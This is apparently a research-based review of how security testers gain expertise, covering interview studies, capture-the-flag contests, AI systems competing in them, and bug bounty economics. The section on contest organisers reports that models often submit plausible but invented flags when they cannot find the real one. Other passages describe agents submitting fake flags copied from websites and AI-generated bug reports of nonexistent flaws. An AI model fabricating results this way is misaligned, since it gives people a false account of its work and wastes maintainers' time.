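Many professional testers do hardly any reverse engineering. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers’ Work*, interviewed twelve offensive-security professionals, mostly in Central Europe, who test websites, company networks and industrial equipment for clients. The interviewees had nine years' experience on average. The interviews lasted about 55 minutes, and the researchers did not watch anyone at work.

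All twelve testers said that experience guided them to vulnerable areas. Some looked for mistakes they had made themselves as programmers, and others for flaws they had exploited before. Eleven drew on what they knew of the technology in use. They often said that the programming language PHP made flaws more likely, and one tester admitted to feeling happy whenever an application used it. Eight spoke of intuition, and one believed in "some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy". When Happe and Cito asked where such feelings came from, testers credited earlier jobs, contests and recent reading about flaws.

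The interviewees disagreed about whether a person can learn this skill. One view was that nobody is born a great hacker, but one interviewee said that the best testers among his peers had behaved like hackers in kindergarten. They agreed that practice improves the skill, whatever a person's natural ability.

Timothy Summers leaned towards the kindergarten view in his dissertation, *How Hackers Think*. He based it partly on interviews with hackers and considered himself one of them. He told Kropko (2015), in *Researcher studies the hacker mind*, that hackers think quite differently from other people and are curious to the point of obsession. One trait he identified was tolerance of ambiguity, the capacity to keep working without knowing what a result means. Good doctors and detectives need the same capacity, so a researcher would have to measure it in other professions too to show that it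 is distinctive of hackers. Happe and Cito objected that Summers worked at a high conceptual level and did not examine how hackers choose what to attack.

Their own interviews show more clearly what tolerating ambiguity involves. A tester sends a website some unusual input and gets an error. The error might indicate a vulnerability, a defence that worked, or an ordinary bug of no use to an attacker. The tester's next step depends on which it is, but asking the client takes time, so testers often have to act on a guess and be ready to drop it.

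Interview findings on the use of written methods seem at first to conflict. Every web tester that Happe and Cito interviewed combined free exploration with systematic checks against a list or standard. But Bugcrowd's *Experience vs methodology*, a doctoral researcher's account of interviews with 15 recognised experts, reports that 12 of them never mentioned a methodology when explaining their decisions. The other three said a methodology helped them organise and report their work. The experts were bounty hunters, contest players and consultants, and each discussed one job of their own choosing.

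The 12 people who did not mention a methodology may still have used one. Votipka and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own counts, since participants who left an idea out might simply have failed to say it. Interviewers using the Critical Decision Method also ask directly about past experience, so they tend to get answers about it. People who choose a memorable job to describe will probably choose one where they had a clever idea over one where a checklist turned up a routine mistake. Bugcrowd also has a commercial interest in its post's explicit conclusion that a crowd with varied histories can find what a methodology can't.

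The accounts are compatible if checklists and experience serve different purposes. The testers Happe and Cito interviewed used checklists largely for quality control, because none wanted to miss a flaw that an attacker later exploited. One admitted that motivation drops after three or four days on the same web application. A checklist keeps a bored tester from skipping checks, but it is less likely to suggest one that its compilers never thought of.

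Experience can also mislead. Happe and Cito warned that testers may find flaws where they habitually look and miss many elsewhere. Each flaw they find then seems to confirm the habit. A tester who always begins with file uploads will collect years of evidence that file uploads are dangerous, but none about the features they never test. Broader experience should reduce this problem, but it can't remove it if the whole profession looks in the same places.

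### What experts could put into words

Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell applies more to some parts of this work than to others. Experts could easily describe the order of their steps, the tools they preferred and the technologies they distrusted. They could also state rules of thumb that could be written down for a beginner. One reverse engineer ignored any function that the rest of the program referred to a hundred times, reasoning that it was probably routine error handling.

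Finders could put other knowledge into words when somebody asked at the right moment. The man who recognised the deck of cards could say exactly what had tipped him off because the interviewer asked while the code was on the screen. In an ordinary interview a month later, he might have said only that he had a feeling about it. Some knowledge that seems tacit may be knowledge that nobody has asked about in enough detail.

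Interviews are less likely to reveal the patterns in Mantovani's recordings. An expert probably couldn't report dismissing a fifth of the blocks in under two seconds each. Few people would guess how they behaved at a fork in the program, where experts went first to the block closer on the screen in 87% of cases and novices did so in 88%. The blurred display may have encouraged this, since a distant block took more effort to reveal. But the recordings don't show why people made these choices. A two-second glance might be instant recognition or a lucky guess, and Mantovani and colleagues said that confirming instant recognition would require other methods, such as measuring brain activity.

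Votipka's sessions captured participants' reasons, but participants were repeating work they had already finished, so they knew the outcome. The interviewer encouraged them to include steps that had led nowhere, but it is hard to recreate confusion about a solved problem, and an explanation given afterwards can be neater than the original thinking. Experts may also lack good records to correct their memories. The experienced reverse engineers interviewed for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) had trouble keeping track of their hypotheses and organising their results.

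Vulnerability finders and companies deliberately kept some of their knowledge private. Several of Votipka's participants would not show confidential details, such as the list of keywords they searched for, but they described the general method. Happe and Cito found that companies extended public checklists for their own use and seldom published the improved versions. In Collins's terms, this is relational tacit knowledge, which its holders could put into words if they were willing.

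Secrecy also affects who takes part. Happe and Cito approached a well-known hacking collective and a YouTuber who teaches hacking, and neither replied. Of the 68 people who answered Votipka's screening survey for the observational study, 42 had enough experience and 16 took part. Fifteen of those 16 were men, as were all twelve of Happe and Cito's interviewees. Samples this small can show the kinds of things experts do, but they provide little evidence of how common each one is in the profession.

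Mantovani and colleagues suggested that teachers could use what the recordings showed to design exercises around a few blocks of code, so that students would learn to match and remember patterns. They were trying to work these ideas into their own institute's courses but had no results from students to report. Experts' ability to judge code at a glance may depend on years of working with varied programs, and a short drill may not reproduce it.

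## Classroom and competition evidence on hacking exercises

Mantovani and colleagues hoped to train beginners on short, focused exercises. Thousands of exercises already exist online, most of them built like capture-the-flag challenges, and security experts often say they learned a lot from them. Teachers and researchers have looked for evidence that people do learn from them. Such evidence has become harder to find since 2025, because AI systems can now solve many of the exercises, so a high score no longer shows that a person solved them.

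### How a contest works

Most CTFs are puzzle contests, which players call jeopardy-style after the television quiz. Organisers publish a board of challenges with different point values, and teams usually attempt them in any order. A challenge might be a small program that asks for a password. The player works out how the program checks the password, finds the mistake in the check and uses it to reveal the flag. She then pastes the flag into the contest website, which immediately accepts or rejects it.

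In *Analysis and Exercises for Engaging Beginners in Online CTF Competitions*, Burns, Rios and colleagues (2017) collected solutions to about 3,600 challenges from 160 contests to see what players practise. The main categories were cryptography, websites, reverse engineering, forensics (recovering hidden data from files), attacks on running programs, and a mixed group that often tests general programming and mathematics. Beginners also lost so much time to chores, such as converting numbers between notations, that Burns and colleagues recommended learning these first.

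After a contest, players publish write-ups, which explain step by step how they solved a challenge. Burns and colleagues used these to define difficulty. They called a challenge easy if a beginner could often solve it right after reading the write-up, and hard if a beginner could not solve it even then. They rated a quarter of all the challenges as hard. Among those that involved attacking a running program, the share was 42%. These ratings were the researchers' own judgements, but they suggest that a good deal of what players know does not reach newcomers through written solutions.

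In attack-defence contests, each team runs its own copy of the same flawed software, looks for the flaws, uses them to steal flags from other teams and repairs its own copy before the others can do the same. Debono (2026) explains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that organisers award points at regular intervals for stolen flags and for keeping the software running, so a team gives up points if it switches everything off to protect itself. Players practise repair as well as attack, but they need opponents who are online at the same time, so the format is hard to offer to someone studying alone.

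### What the exercises teach and what they leave out

*HackEd* (unrelated to Steinmetz's book *Hacked*) is the broadest review of the exercises as teaching. Votipka, Eric Zhang and Michelle Mazurek examined 31 popular online exercises and completed 313 of their challenges. They looked for practices recommended in research on learning, then asked the organisers of 15 exercises to explain their choices.

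The exercises did well at getting students started. Twenty-three let students choose challenges to suit their experience, and 29 had some challenges that built on earlier ones. All but three offered hints or let students ask the organisers questions. Eighteen had a forum or chat channel, and most of those without one had begun as live contests, where competitors have little reason to help each other. Eighteen used encouraging language, but five talked down to beginners. One site told people who failed its first challenge that others would make fun of them.

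The exercises did much less to help students apply a lesson elsewhere. Suppose a student breaks a simple cipher by trying every key, and later recovers a scrambled password by trying every word in a dictionary. Both attacks work because there are few enough possibilities to try them all, and a student who notices this can apply the idea to systems unlike either puzzle. Only six exercises explained when to use a technique in other settings, and only five explained why. Nine organisers said they had never considered prompting students to reflect on what they had learned.

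Nineteen exercises gave students no direct feedback except whether the flag was right. Only five included practice in writing or repairing secure code, which organisers said was hard to mark automatically. Only nine had any programs of realistic size. Google's organisers defended using smaller programs by saying that players enjoy solving the problem, but that searching for it first, as real work requires, either comes down to luck or takes most of the weekend. The experts in Votipka's earlier studies relied most on experience during that search.

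Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek recorded whether each exercise used certain teaching practices, but did not judge how well it used them or test any students. Their review shows that the exercises lack several practices that help people learn other subjects. It can't show how much less hackers learn as a result.

### Where beginners get stuck

Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, watched 37 beginners try to exploit small flawed programs. All of them could already read the programming language and knew something about how processors work. They had an hour for each program, and the interviewer gave a more revealing hint every ten minutes. They solved only 41% of the 51 challenges they attempted.

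Thirty of the 37 made no progress until a hint identified the kind of flaw they were looking for. They didn't know what to type into a search engine without a name for it, a problem Mattei and colleagues call search paralysis. One participant ran seven searches in six minutes and admitted there was little logic to them.

Finding the right page often didn't help either. Two participants reached the same forum post. One went back to it nine times and completed the step, but the other had to start searching again because the post relied on a tool without explaining how to use it. Whoever wrote the post probably didn't realise anyone would need the explanation, which would make it an example of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

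Mistakes were most common at the last stage, when participants had to deliver their attack to the program. Many had the right idea but entered an address in the wrong notation. Eight had a solution that worked on their own copy of the program but struggled to send it to the server that held the flag. These are failures of routine technique, so a beginner who gives up at this point may still be capable of adversarial thinking. Organisers could remove many of these obstacles with a reference sheet shown at the right moment, though Mattei and colleagues did not test whether students who got past these obstacles would learn more.

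Ten participants were reluctant to read write-ups of similar challenges because they thought it would spoil the fun or break the spirit of the exercise. Mattei and colleagues think organisers should remove this stigma. The five people excluded from the study for being too experienced all said they would go straight to a write-up if they had to look something up.

### Classroom comparisons

*Impact of Capture The Flag (CTF)-style vs. Traditional Exercises* (Cole, 2022) compared two kinds of practical work in an introductory security class. Traditional exercises gave students step-by-step instructions, while CTF-style exercises had them work out their own approach and rewarded success with a flag. Students reported significantly higher motivation for the CTF-style work, but their scores on related exam questions did not differ significantly.

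Cole concluded that students gained motivation without learning less. That is a fair reading, but the study only failed to detect a difference in learning, which is weaker than showing there was none, and exam questions may not test the skills an open-ended exercise trains. If adversarial expertise takes thousands of hours to build, an exercise that motivates students to keep practising for years may be more useful than one that raises this term's marks.

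CTF scores are a poor substitute for an exam. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) analysed the results of 37 students who were set two CTF games as homework in a course in Singapore. Scores on the required challenges had a correlation of only 0.31 with exam marks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Including optional bonus challenges raised the correlation to 0.49. Students had almost a month for each game and most of the hints were free, so at least half of them got full marks on the required challenges, and those scores could no longer separate strong students from weak ones.

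The hints were less useful than the teachers had hoped. There were only 7 challenges out of 19 in which the typical student who opened a hint then found the flag within an hour. Vykopal and colleagues recommended testing hints on teaching assistants and telling students what each hint covers, so that students don't open one that repeats what they already know.

Vykopal and colleagues also found signs of copying. Eight times, a student submitted a correct flag to the wrong challenge. In two cases, the flag belonged to a challenge the student had not yet unlocked, so it almost certainly came from a classmate. They cite earlier work by Chothia and Novakovic, who found that the flags students submitted agreed closely with their marks for written explanations of the same challenges, but warned that marking by flags alone could encourage plagiarism.

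### Teaching adversarial thinking directly

Some teachers have tried to teach the hacker's way of thinking directly, instead of waiting for students to absorb it from puzzles. Hamman (2020), a cybersecurity educator, objected that "thinking like a hacker" is too vague a goal to plan lessons around or assess. Hamman's alternative draws on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory of intelligence and has three parts: technical ability, an unconventional perspective, and strategic reasoning (anticipating what an opponent will do). In the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, Hamman calls strategic reasoning a blind spot in security courses, even though it is relatively easy to teach.

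Hamman tested this with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Students took a test before and after two hours of basic instruction, and became significantly better at anticipating other people's strategic choices. This is encouraging evidence that a teacher can improve part of the security mindset quickly, which Schneier had doubted. But the experiment did not measure whether students got better at finding vulnerabilities, which is a different skill.

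There is also reason to expect limited transfer because, as the security expert Fred Schneider has pointed out, game theory specifies every move open to each player, while a central difficulty in security is working out what the possible moves are. For example, game theory can tell a guard how to divide the night between two doors, but a burglar with adversarial expertise would notice that he could also get in through a window.

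In *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, Young and Krishnamurthi (2021) asked students in an introductory computing course about systems far beyond their technical knowledge, to see whether beginners could analyse them at all and whether they would consider social as well as technical weaknesses. They argued that the same kind of thinking applies to the dangers of social networks and machine learning, neither of which has a category on a standard CTF board.

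### What the format assumes

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) has to be fair and finish on time, so its designers build in several assumptions. *CTFs in the AI Era* (Include Security, 2026) gives a security-firm tester's comparison of CTFs with professional penetration tests, and most of the differences below come from it.

| Feature | Puzzle contest | Search of a live system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a flaw | Certain, because the author planted one | Unknown, and there may be nothing serious to find |
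| Type of flaw | Technical, usually in a category named on the board | Technical, organisational or social |
| Size of the target | Often one program or a few web pages | Up to millions of lines of code, some of it unavailable to the tester |
| Sign of success | The flag | A judgement about whether the behaviour is a flaw and how much it matters |
| Time needed | Minutes to a couple of days | Days or weeks, often with no natural end |
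| Cost of a mistake | Disqualification at worst | Possible damage to a system that people depend on |
| Final product | The flag, with an optional write-up | A report that helps the owner decide what to do |

A CTF player knows that a flaw exists, so after five fruitless hours she can be sure that it is still there and that it makes sense to carry on. Suppose instead that she is testing a live system, thinks there is an even chance that it contains a serious flaw, and would find such a flaw 60% of the time in five hours of searching. If she finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. She then has to decide whether that is low enough to stop and how to describe the remaining doubt to the owner, and CTFs give no practice in either decision.

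The flag also spares players the step that Votipka and colleagues call vulnerability recognition. A professional who reports that anyone can read a set of records may learn that the owner meant them to be public. Someone who learned from CTFs will have had little practice asking what a system is for. Testers who try to elicit harmful output from an AI model have no flag either.

The puzzles are still useful because each can isolate one type of flaw for practice, as scales isolate one skill for a music student. But players whose experience comes mostly from contests may search too long where nothing is wrong and overlook problems that don't stem from a technical flaw. This is an inference from the format, since the classroom studies did not follow players into their jobs.

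### AI systems enter the contests

The features that make CTFs easy to mark also suit AI systems, which can try many approaches quickly and get immediate feedback on each. Write-ups also give developers plenty of training material.

Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven competitions in 2025. In picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for school students, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and finished 297th of 10,460 teams. The training company Hack The Box ran a contest between AI systems and people that spring, and Claude solved 19 of its 20 challenges. It solved none at PlaidCTF or in the qualifying round for DEF CON's contest, two of the hardest events. At an event hosted by Airbnb, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. Some failures were unlike those of human players. In a network defense contest, Claude could never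 log on to one server because it displayed an animated aquarium that filled up the model's working memory.

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity AI* that a rival agent they developed also solved 19 of 20 challenges at the Hack The Box event and ranked first among the AI teams. Several AI teams had almost identical scores, so speed decided their order. The paper concluded that agents had reached a ceiling on standard puzzles.

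In November 2025, Hack The Box gave human teams and AI-assisted teams the same 36 challenges. The AI-assisted teams as a group solved them at 3.2 times the human rate, but among the top 5% of teams the advantage shrank to 1.69 times. One human team solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32, according to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026). That article appeared in August 2026, nine months after the contest, and easier contests had already changed a great deal by then.

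At the BSidesSF contest in spring 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge, and the top ten had fully automated their solving. The Include Security tester, who placed fifth in 2025 playing alone, estimated that the same performance without AI would have placed about 75th a year later. In picoCTF 2026, the top fifty teams all finished with the same perfect score. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five.

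AI systems did less well against human experts and in live defence. Yoo Seon-hee (2026) reported for the Korean outlet Newsway that the first AI entrant in the finals of Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, placed 18th in July. In a contest where teams of eight students defend networks against professional attackers, Anthropic's team of up to 32 agents finished seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). These results are for the models of mid-2026, and newer models may already have narrowed the gap.

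### People working with AI

Most players now use AI alongside their own skills. Tang, Janis and colleagues studied how in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). They ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges, gave 41 participants an AI assistant and recorded 2,299 messages. They also tested autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96 in computing fees.

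Many participants had planned to work with the assistant step by step, but under time pressure they began handing it whole challenges. Those with more security knowledge wrote more detailed requests and got better results. Beginners often went "answer shopping", asking repeatedly for a solution in the hope of a better one. Tang and colleagues concluded that people's poor requests were often a bigger obstacle than the model's reasoning. But the agents also had their own tools and ran on particular Claude models, so poor requests may explain only part of the gap.

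Some participants with little or no knowledge of CTFs used the assistant to learn the concepts they lacked, then solved challenges that would otherwise have been beyond them. By contrast, one beginner in Mattei's study had a chatbot solve the challenge and could not explain why the solution worked. Whether such a tool teaches students or does their thinking for them apparently depends on what they ask it to do.

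Strong players have adopted AI readily. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams had AI agents. This does not show how much the agents helped, because good teams were more likely to bring them.

### How organisers and players responded

The organisers of RITSEC, a university contest, banned players from using AI to solve challenges in 2026. The challenges lead, who blogs as sylvie.fyi (2026), described how the organisers enforced the ban. They wrote a few challenges that a competent person would need perhaps half an hour to understand but a model could solve almost instantly, then looked more closely at teams that finished them too fast. The clearest sign of AI use was a plausible but invented flag, which models often produce when they can't find the real one. The organisers also asked teams they suspected to explain their solutions. Honest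 players did so enthusiastically, while others sent immaculate documents that a model had obviously written.

The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Thirty-six of the world's 50 top-ranked teams took part, and only eight of them avoided disqualification. Anthropic staff had run one of the disqualified teams, and someone at the company later said it was adding safeguards against a repeat. The organisers checked only the top of the scoreboard, so there were probably more violations than they found.

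KalmarCTF took a gentler approach. Teams could declare that they made little use of AI and compete on a separate scoreboard, which had no prizes so that nobody would be tempted to lie. Organisers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, added challenges about AI agents to their student contest, according to its *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026). Other contests make an AI model the target. Debono's firm, OtterSec, offered $100,000 for new formats that measure how well a team does, rather than only whether it found the flag. In one trial, teams reverse-engineered a shooting game and wrote programs to beat one another at it.

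Kearns and colleagues see promise in attack-defence contests because players have to adapt to live opponents. Debono is less sure, arguing that these contests favour large, well-prepared teams and that clever ways of exploiting the scoring can matter more than finding flaws. AI may also speed up much of the work.

In *The CTF scene is dead* (kabir.au, 2026), a player from a leading international team wrote that newcomers used to be able to watch themselves improve on the scoreboard and earn places on better teams. If automated teams rank above them, beginners have a reason to use AI before they have developed any instincts of their own. The post recommends practice websites, where nobody gains much by cheating. Newcomers may also lose their apprenticeship, in Lave and Wenger's sense, because AI agents now finish the easy challenges first.

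### What the exercise still trains

A CTF can still train someone who solves the challenges themselves, even if a score no longer proves that a person solved them. A student who takes apart a small program by hand sees the same patterns even if a model could have found the flag in five minutes. She may need those patterns to judge a model's work. During picoCTF 2026, some players' agents copied fake flags from websites and submitted them without checking, and the players found out only when the organisers disqualified them.

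The picoCTF records are weak evidence that players may be learning less. Of the people who returned for a second contest before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some of the later group relied on AI and developed less skill. But percentile rank depends on how everyone else performs, so someone can learn a great deal and still fall in the ranking if newcomers have better tools. The records also don't show who used AI.

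The closest controlled evidence that Kearns and colleagues cite comes from high-school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues found that doing better with AI help did not reliably make students more competent without it. A similar experiment in security would randomly assign beginners to work alone, with an AI tutor that only gives hints, or with an agent that can solve the whole challenge. Some weeks later, all of them would tackle an unfamiliar program without help. A second program with no planted flaw would test whether they could also recognise when to stop looking.

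Carnegie Mellon is developing challenges that require students to explain their method and its limits, along with classroom contests where teachers can see who is doing the work. Explanations are harder to copy than flags, but they favour articulate students. A teacher would probably learn more by watching a student work through an unfamiliar program, as Votipka did with experts, though this would take about an hour per student.

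## Bug bounty records and studies of bounty workers

Bug bounty hunters search real products for flaws that nobody planted, so they may find nothing. Companies record every report and payment, which gives researchers far more data on this kind of search than interviews or classrooms can. These records also show how pay affects what skilled people look for.

Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, pioneered bug bounty programmes in 1995, and Google and Facebook made them famous in the early 2010s. Most bounty hunters now work through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which connect them with companies and handle payments.

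### From scope to payment

A company first publishes a scope, which lists the products hunters may attack and the kinds of flaw the company will pay for. A reward table sets the payment for each flaw by its severity. Anyone can join a public programme, but only invited hunters can join a private one.

Suppose a hunter discovers that a shop's website lets her read other customers' orders. She writes a report with steps to reproduce the problem. Someone at the company or the platform triages it by checking whether the flaw is real, in scope and new, and how serious it is. If another hunter reported it first, hers is a duplicate and usually earns nothing. If her report is accepted, the company pays her and the platform adds points to her reputation score, which can bring invitations to private programmes.

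The company still has to fix the flaw, which can be hard. Plantin and Hurel (2025), in *The platformization of cybersecurity*, interviewed 13 people who manage bounty programmes. The managers complained of "noise", meaning duplicates, reports outside the scope, and raw output from automated scanners. Once they had a valid report, they had to work out which colleague was responsible for the product and persuade that person to act. One manager compared the job to telling colleagues that they have an ugly baby. Another warned a colleague that an internal document had no protection, and the colleague replied that this didn't matter because people didn't have the link.

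Managers and hunters also negotiate over when to publish. Hunters want to show their work to future employers and to one another, while the company wants time to repair the product and let customers install the fix. Managers often mentioned a period of 90 days. This practice, known as coordinated disclosure, is much calmer than the public fights over disclosure in the 1990s. In private programmes, though, hunters have usually signed an agreement not to publish without permission, so others can't learn from what they found.

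### What the payment records show

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner compared three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 bounties for Firefox, or roughly $3,000 each. Mozilla paid a fixed amount, whereas Google usually paid little but offered a few very large rewards. The browsers also differed in how they were built and in how many serious flaws they had, so Google's lower average cost may not mean that its reward structure was better value.

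The programmes were good value for both companies. Bounty hunters found about a quarter of the vulnerabilities each company patched and announced. According to Network Computing, the researchers calculated that rewards cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 for one developer on a browser security team. The comparison looks so favourable partly because it leaves out the hours hunters spent finding nothing. The most common number of rewards per recipient was one, and bounties seldom added up to a full-time salary.

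Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Hunters typically found many bugs in the first weeks, and then the rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme receives about a fifth as many valid reports in its 52nd week as in its first.

They also estimated what a hunter could expect to earn by staying with one programme. A hunter's total reward grew as k^1.40, where k is the number of flaws found there, because later finds paid better. But the frequency of hunters reaching that number fell as k^-1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff proportional to k^-0.45. Going from one flaw to ten therefore multiplies the reward by about 25 but divides the odds by about 71, so the expected payoff drops by almost two-thirds. Across all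 35 programmes together, the expected payoff instead rose slowly, as k^0.19. Hunters did better by moving to other programmes, and many apparently did so. Each new programme that opened in a given month coincided with about 1.2 fewer reports at an existing one.

Maillart and colleagues took this as evidence that each hunter has a particular mix of skills and habits, and so soon runs out of flaws to find in any one product. They advised companies to put more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping successful ones. Their interpretation fits Happe and Cito's worry that testers find flaws where they habitually look. However, the records include payments but not hours worked, so they can't distinguish a hunter who found three flaws and left for a better-paid programme from one who stayed another month without finding a fourth. It is therefore unclear whether hunters stopped finding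 flaws in a product because they had reached the limits of their skill or because moving on was a sensible career decision.

A change in Google's rewards gives better evidence about cause and effect. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Google researchers, examined 957 flaws that 487 people found in 2023 and 2024. Finds in the top tier rose from 0.33 a month before the change to 3.33 after it. The numbers are small, about six flaws in 18 months and then 20 in six months, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

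Hunters responded much less overall. Wang and colleagues estimated that doubling the average payment would bring in only about 20% more flaws. When they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which had got their own programme that October, the overall increase disappeared but the increase in top-tier flaws remained.

The number of newcomers barely changed after the rise in rewards, and the vast majority of newcomers never find a valid flaw. But a small group of new hunters arrived who were productive from the start, and established hunters found more of the most valuable flaws. Six months is too short to turn a beginner into an expert, so the money probably redirected existing expertise. Some of it may have come from other companies' programmes, which would then have lost part of what Google gained. Wang and colleagues couldn't check whether this happened, or whether Google's own engineers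 would have found the same flaws.

### What hunters learn

Unlike CTFs, bounties give hunters practice in choosing where to search, deciding when to give up, and judging whether odd behaviour is a flaw. Their drawback is poor feedback, since a company may take weeks to answer a report and may then close it without explaining why.

Hunters value learning highly. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. They converted the ratings into weights, so that the probability of a hunter ranking one benefit above another is the first benefit's weight divided by the sum of both weights. Money had a weight of 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter would rank money above learning only about 53% of the time. Reputation had a weight of 0.048,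 so a hunter would rank learning above it 78% of the time.

The low score for reputation surprised the researchers, since other studies had treated it as a major motive. Reputation may be useful mainly as a means to other things. Nine interviewees said that companies take reports less seriously when the hunter has no reputation, which makes it hard for a beginner to build one. The score may also be low because few people like to admit that they care about status.

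Eighteen of the 24 interviewees mentioned learning from reports that other hunters had published, by far the most common way to learn. Nine said the reports showed them how someone else had approached a problem. One hunter had to learn GraphQL, a language for requesting data, before searching for a flaw in a system that used it. Twelve interviewees preferred new programmes, as Maillart's figures would predict, but six preferred older ones. One of those six pointed out that a young programme has fewer reports to learn from.

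Published reports also encourage copying. When a new technique appears, hunters rush to try it on other programmes before anyone else does. Companies benefit because they hear about a known weakness quickly, but a hunter who does only this gets little practice in finding anything new.

Chinese platforms let hunters register as teams, which closely resemble the communities of practice that Lave and Wenger described. In *Study club, labor union, or start-up*, Piao, Hrle and colleagues (2025) collected rankings from 85 platforms and found that 46% of users belonged to a team. Team members were more than twice as productive as hunters who worked alone. In 18 interviews, hunters described teams that taught their members, bargained with platforms and shared income. Selection probably explains some of the difference in productivity, because teams prefer to invite hunters who are already good. A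 fairer test would compare the same hunters before and after they joined a team.

A programme's scope limits what hunters learn as well as what they report. Akgul's participants ranked scope as the most important factor in choosing a programme, and most interviewees wanted a wide one. One objected that real attackers "don't have scopes" and go after the target. Two hunters said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument about whether it was in scope. Hunters also earn no bounty for showing that a product is sound.

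### Who pays for the search

Companies pay bounty hunters only for the flaws they find, so the rest of their work is unpaid. In *Bounty Everything* (2022), Ellis and Stevens call this piecework. Drawing on interviews with hackers, they argue that companies welcome a diverse workforce to their bounty programmes but deny it the security and access that their own staff have.

Akgul's respondents had similar complaints. Nine of the 24 interviewees worried about irregular or uncertain payment, and four kept a full-time job for stability. Of the 115 survey respondents who gave their income from bounties, 12 earned at least $75,000 a year and 33 earned less than $1,000. How serious this is depends on where people live and how many hours they work. Plantin and Hurel quote Katie Moussouris, who helped set up some of the first bounty programmes, as saying that skilled hunters rarely make a good living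 "by Western standards". The largest group in Akgul's survey lived in South Asia, where a few thousand dollars buys much more.

An invented example shows how the bounty system influences which work hunters choose. A hunter has a month to spend. She could look for ten shallow flaws that pay $300 each, with a 40% chance of being the first to report each one, for an average of $1,200 (10 × $300 × 0.4). Or she could spend the whole month on one deep flaw that pays $10,000, with a 10% chance of success, for an average of $1,000.

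The shallow flaws pay slightly better on average and are much safer. If the ten chances are independent, she has less than a 1% chance of earning nothing all month, compared with 90% if she goes after the deep flaw. A hunter with rent to pay would need much more than $10,000 to find the gamble attractive, which may be one reason Google had to triple its top reward to get more of the flaws it most wanted.

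Now suppose that AI tools let thousands of people find the same shallow flaws, and her chance of being the first to report each one falls to 10%. Her ten reports are then worth only $300 on average, so the deep flaw is the better choice, as it is whenever that chance is below one in three. But this assumes that the tools don't help with deep flaws. If other people's tools also cut her chance of reporting the deep flaw first to 2%, it is worth $200 on average and the shallow reports are again the better choice, though both options now pay little.

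In this example, the hunters bear most of the financial risk. If ten of them each spend a month on a deep flaw like this, on average one earns $10,000 and the other nine earn nothing, so the company gets ten months of skilled work for $10,000. But the nine who fail don't send in reports, so the company doesn't learn which parts of the product they examined or how carefully, as it could from a salaried tester's notes. If a bounty programme has had no recent reports, the product might be secure, or hunters might have stopped looking.

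Google sometimes gives grants, often to its top hunters, which can make searching less risky. Ellis and Stevens argue more broadly that badly designed bounties can help companies keep releasing unfinished software, because a pool of insecurely employed workers will find the flaws later. That is plausible, but showing that bounties make software worse would require comparing similar companies with and without them, which can't be done using payment records from a company that already has a bounty.

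### AI-written reports

A language model can write a convincing report of a nonexistent flaw in a few seconds, but a person may need an hour to rule it out. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of the reports so far that year described real vulnerabilities. If each false report takes half an hour to rule out, that is nine and a half hours wasted for every real flaw. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

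Ending bounty payments removes the incentive to submit a false report in the hope of being paid, but it also removes the reward for real findings. AI tools can also produce very good reports. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl project a long list of problems found with the help of AI-based tools, and its developers fixed dozens of them. As models improve, small projects may have more trouble with true reports, because someone has to fix each flaw.

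The platforms describe the change more positively. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, says in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that payments to hunters rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. She expects routine findings to earn less as automated tools pick them up. In a HackerOne survey, 68% of hunters said AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher rewards, the same switch as in the example above.

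HackerOne makes its money from bounties, so Sprague has a financial interest in saying that AI strengthens them. Her figures may be right, but total payments can rise while most hunters earn less if larger rewards go to fewer people. Hunters who gave up because of AI were also less likely to answer the survey.

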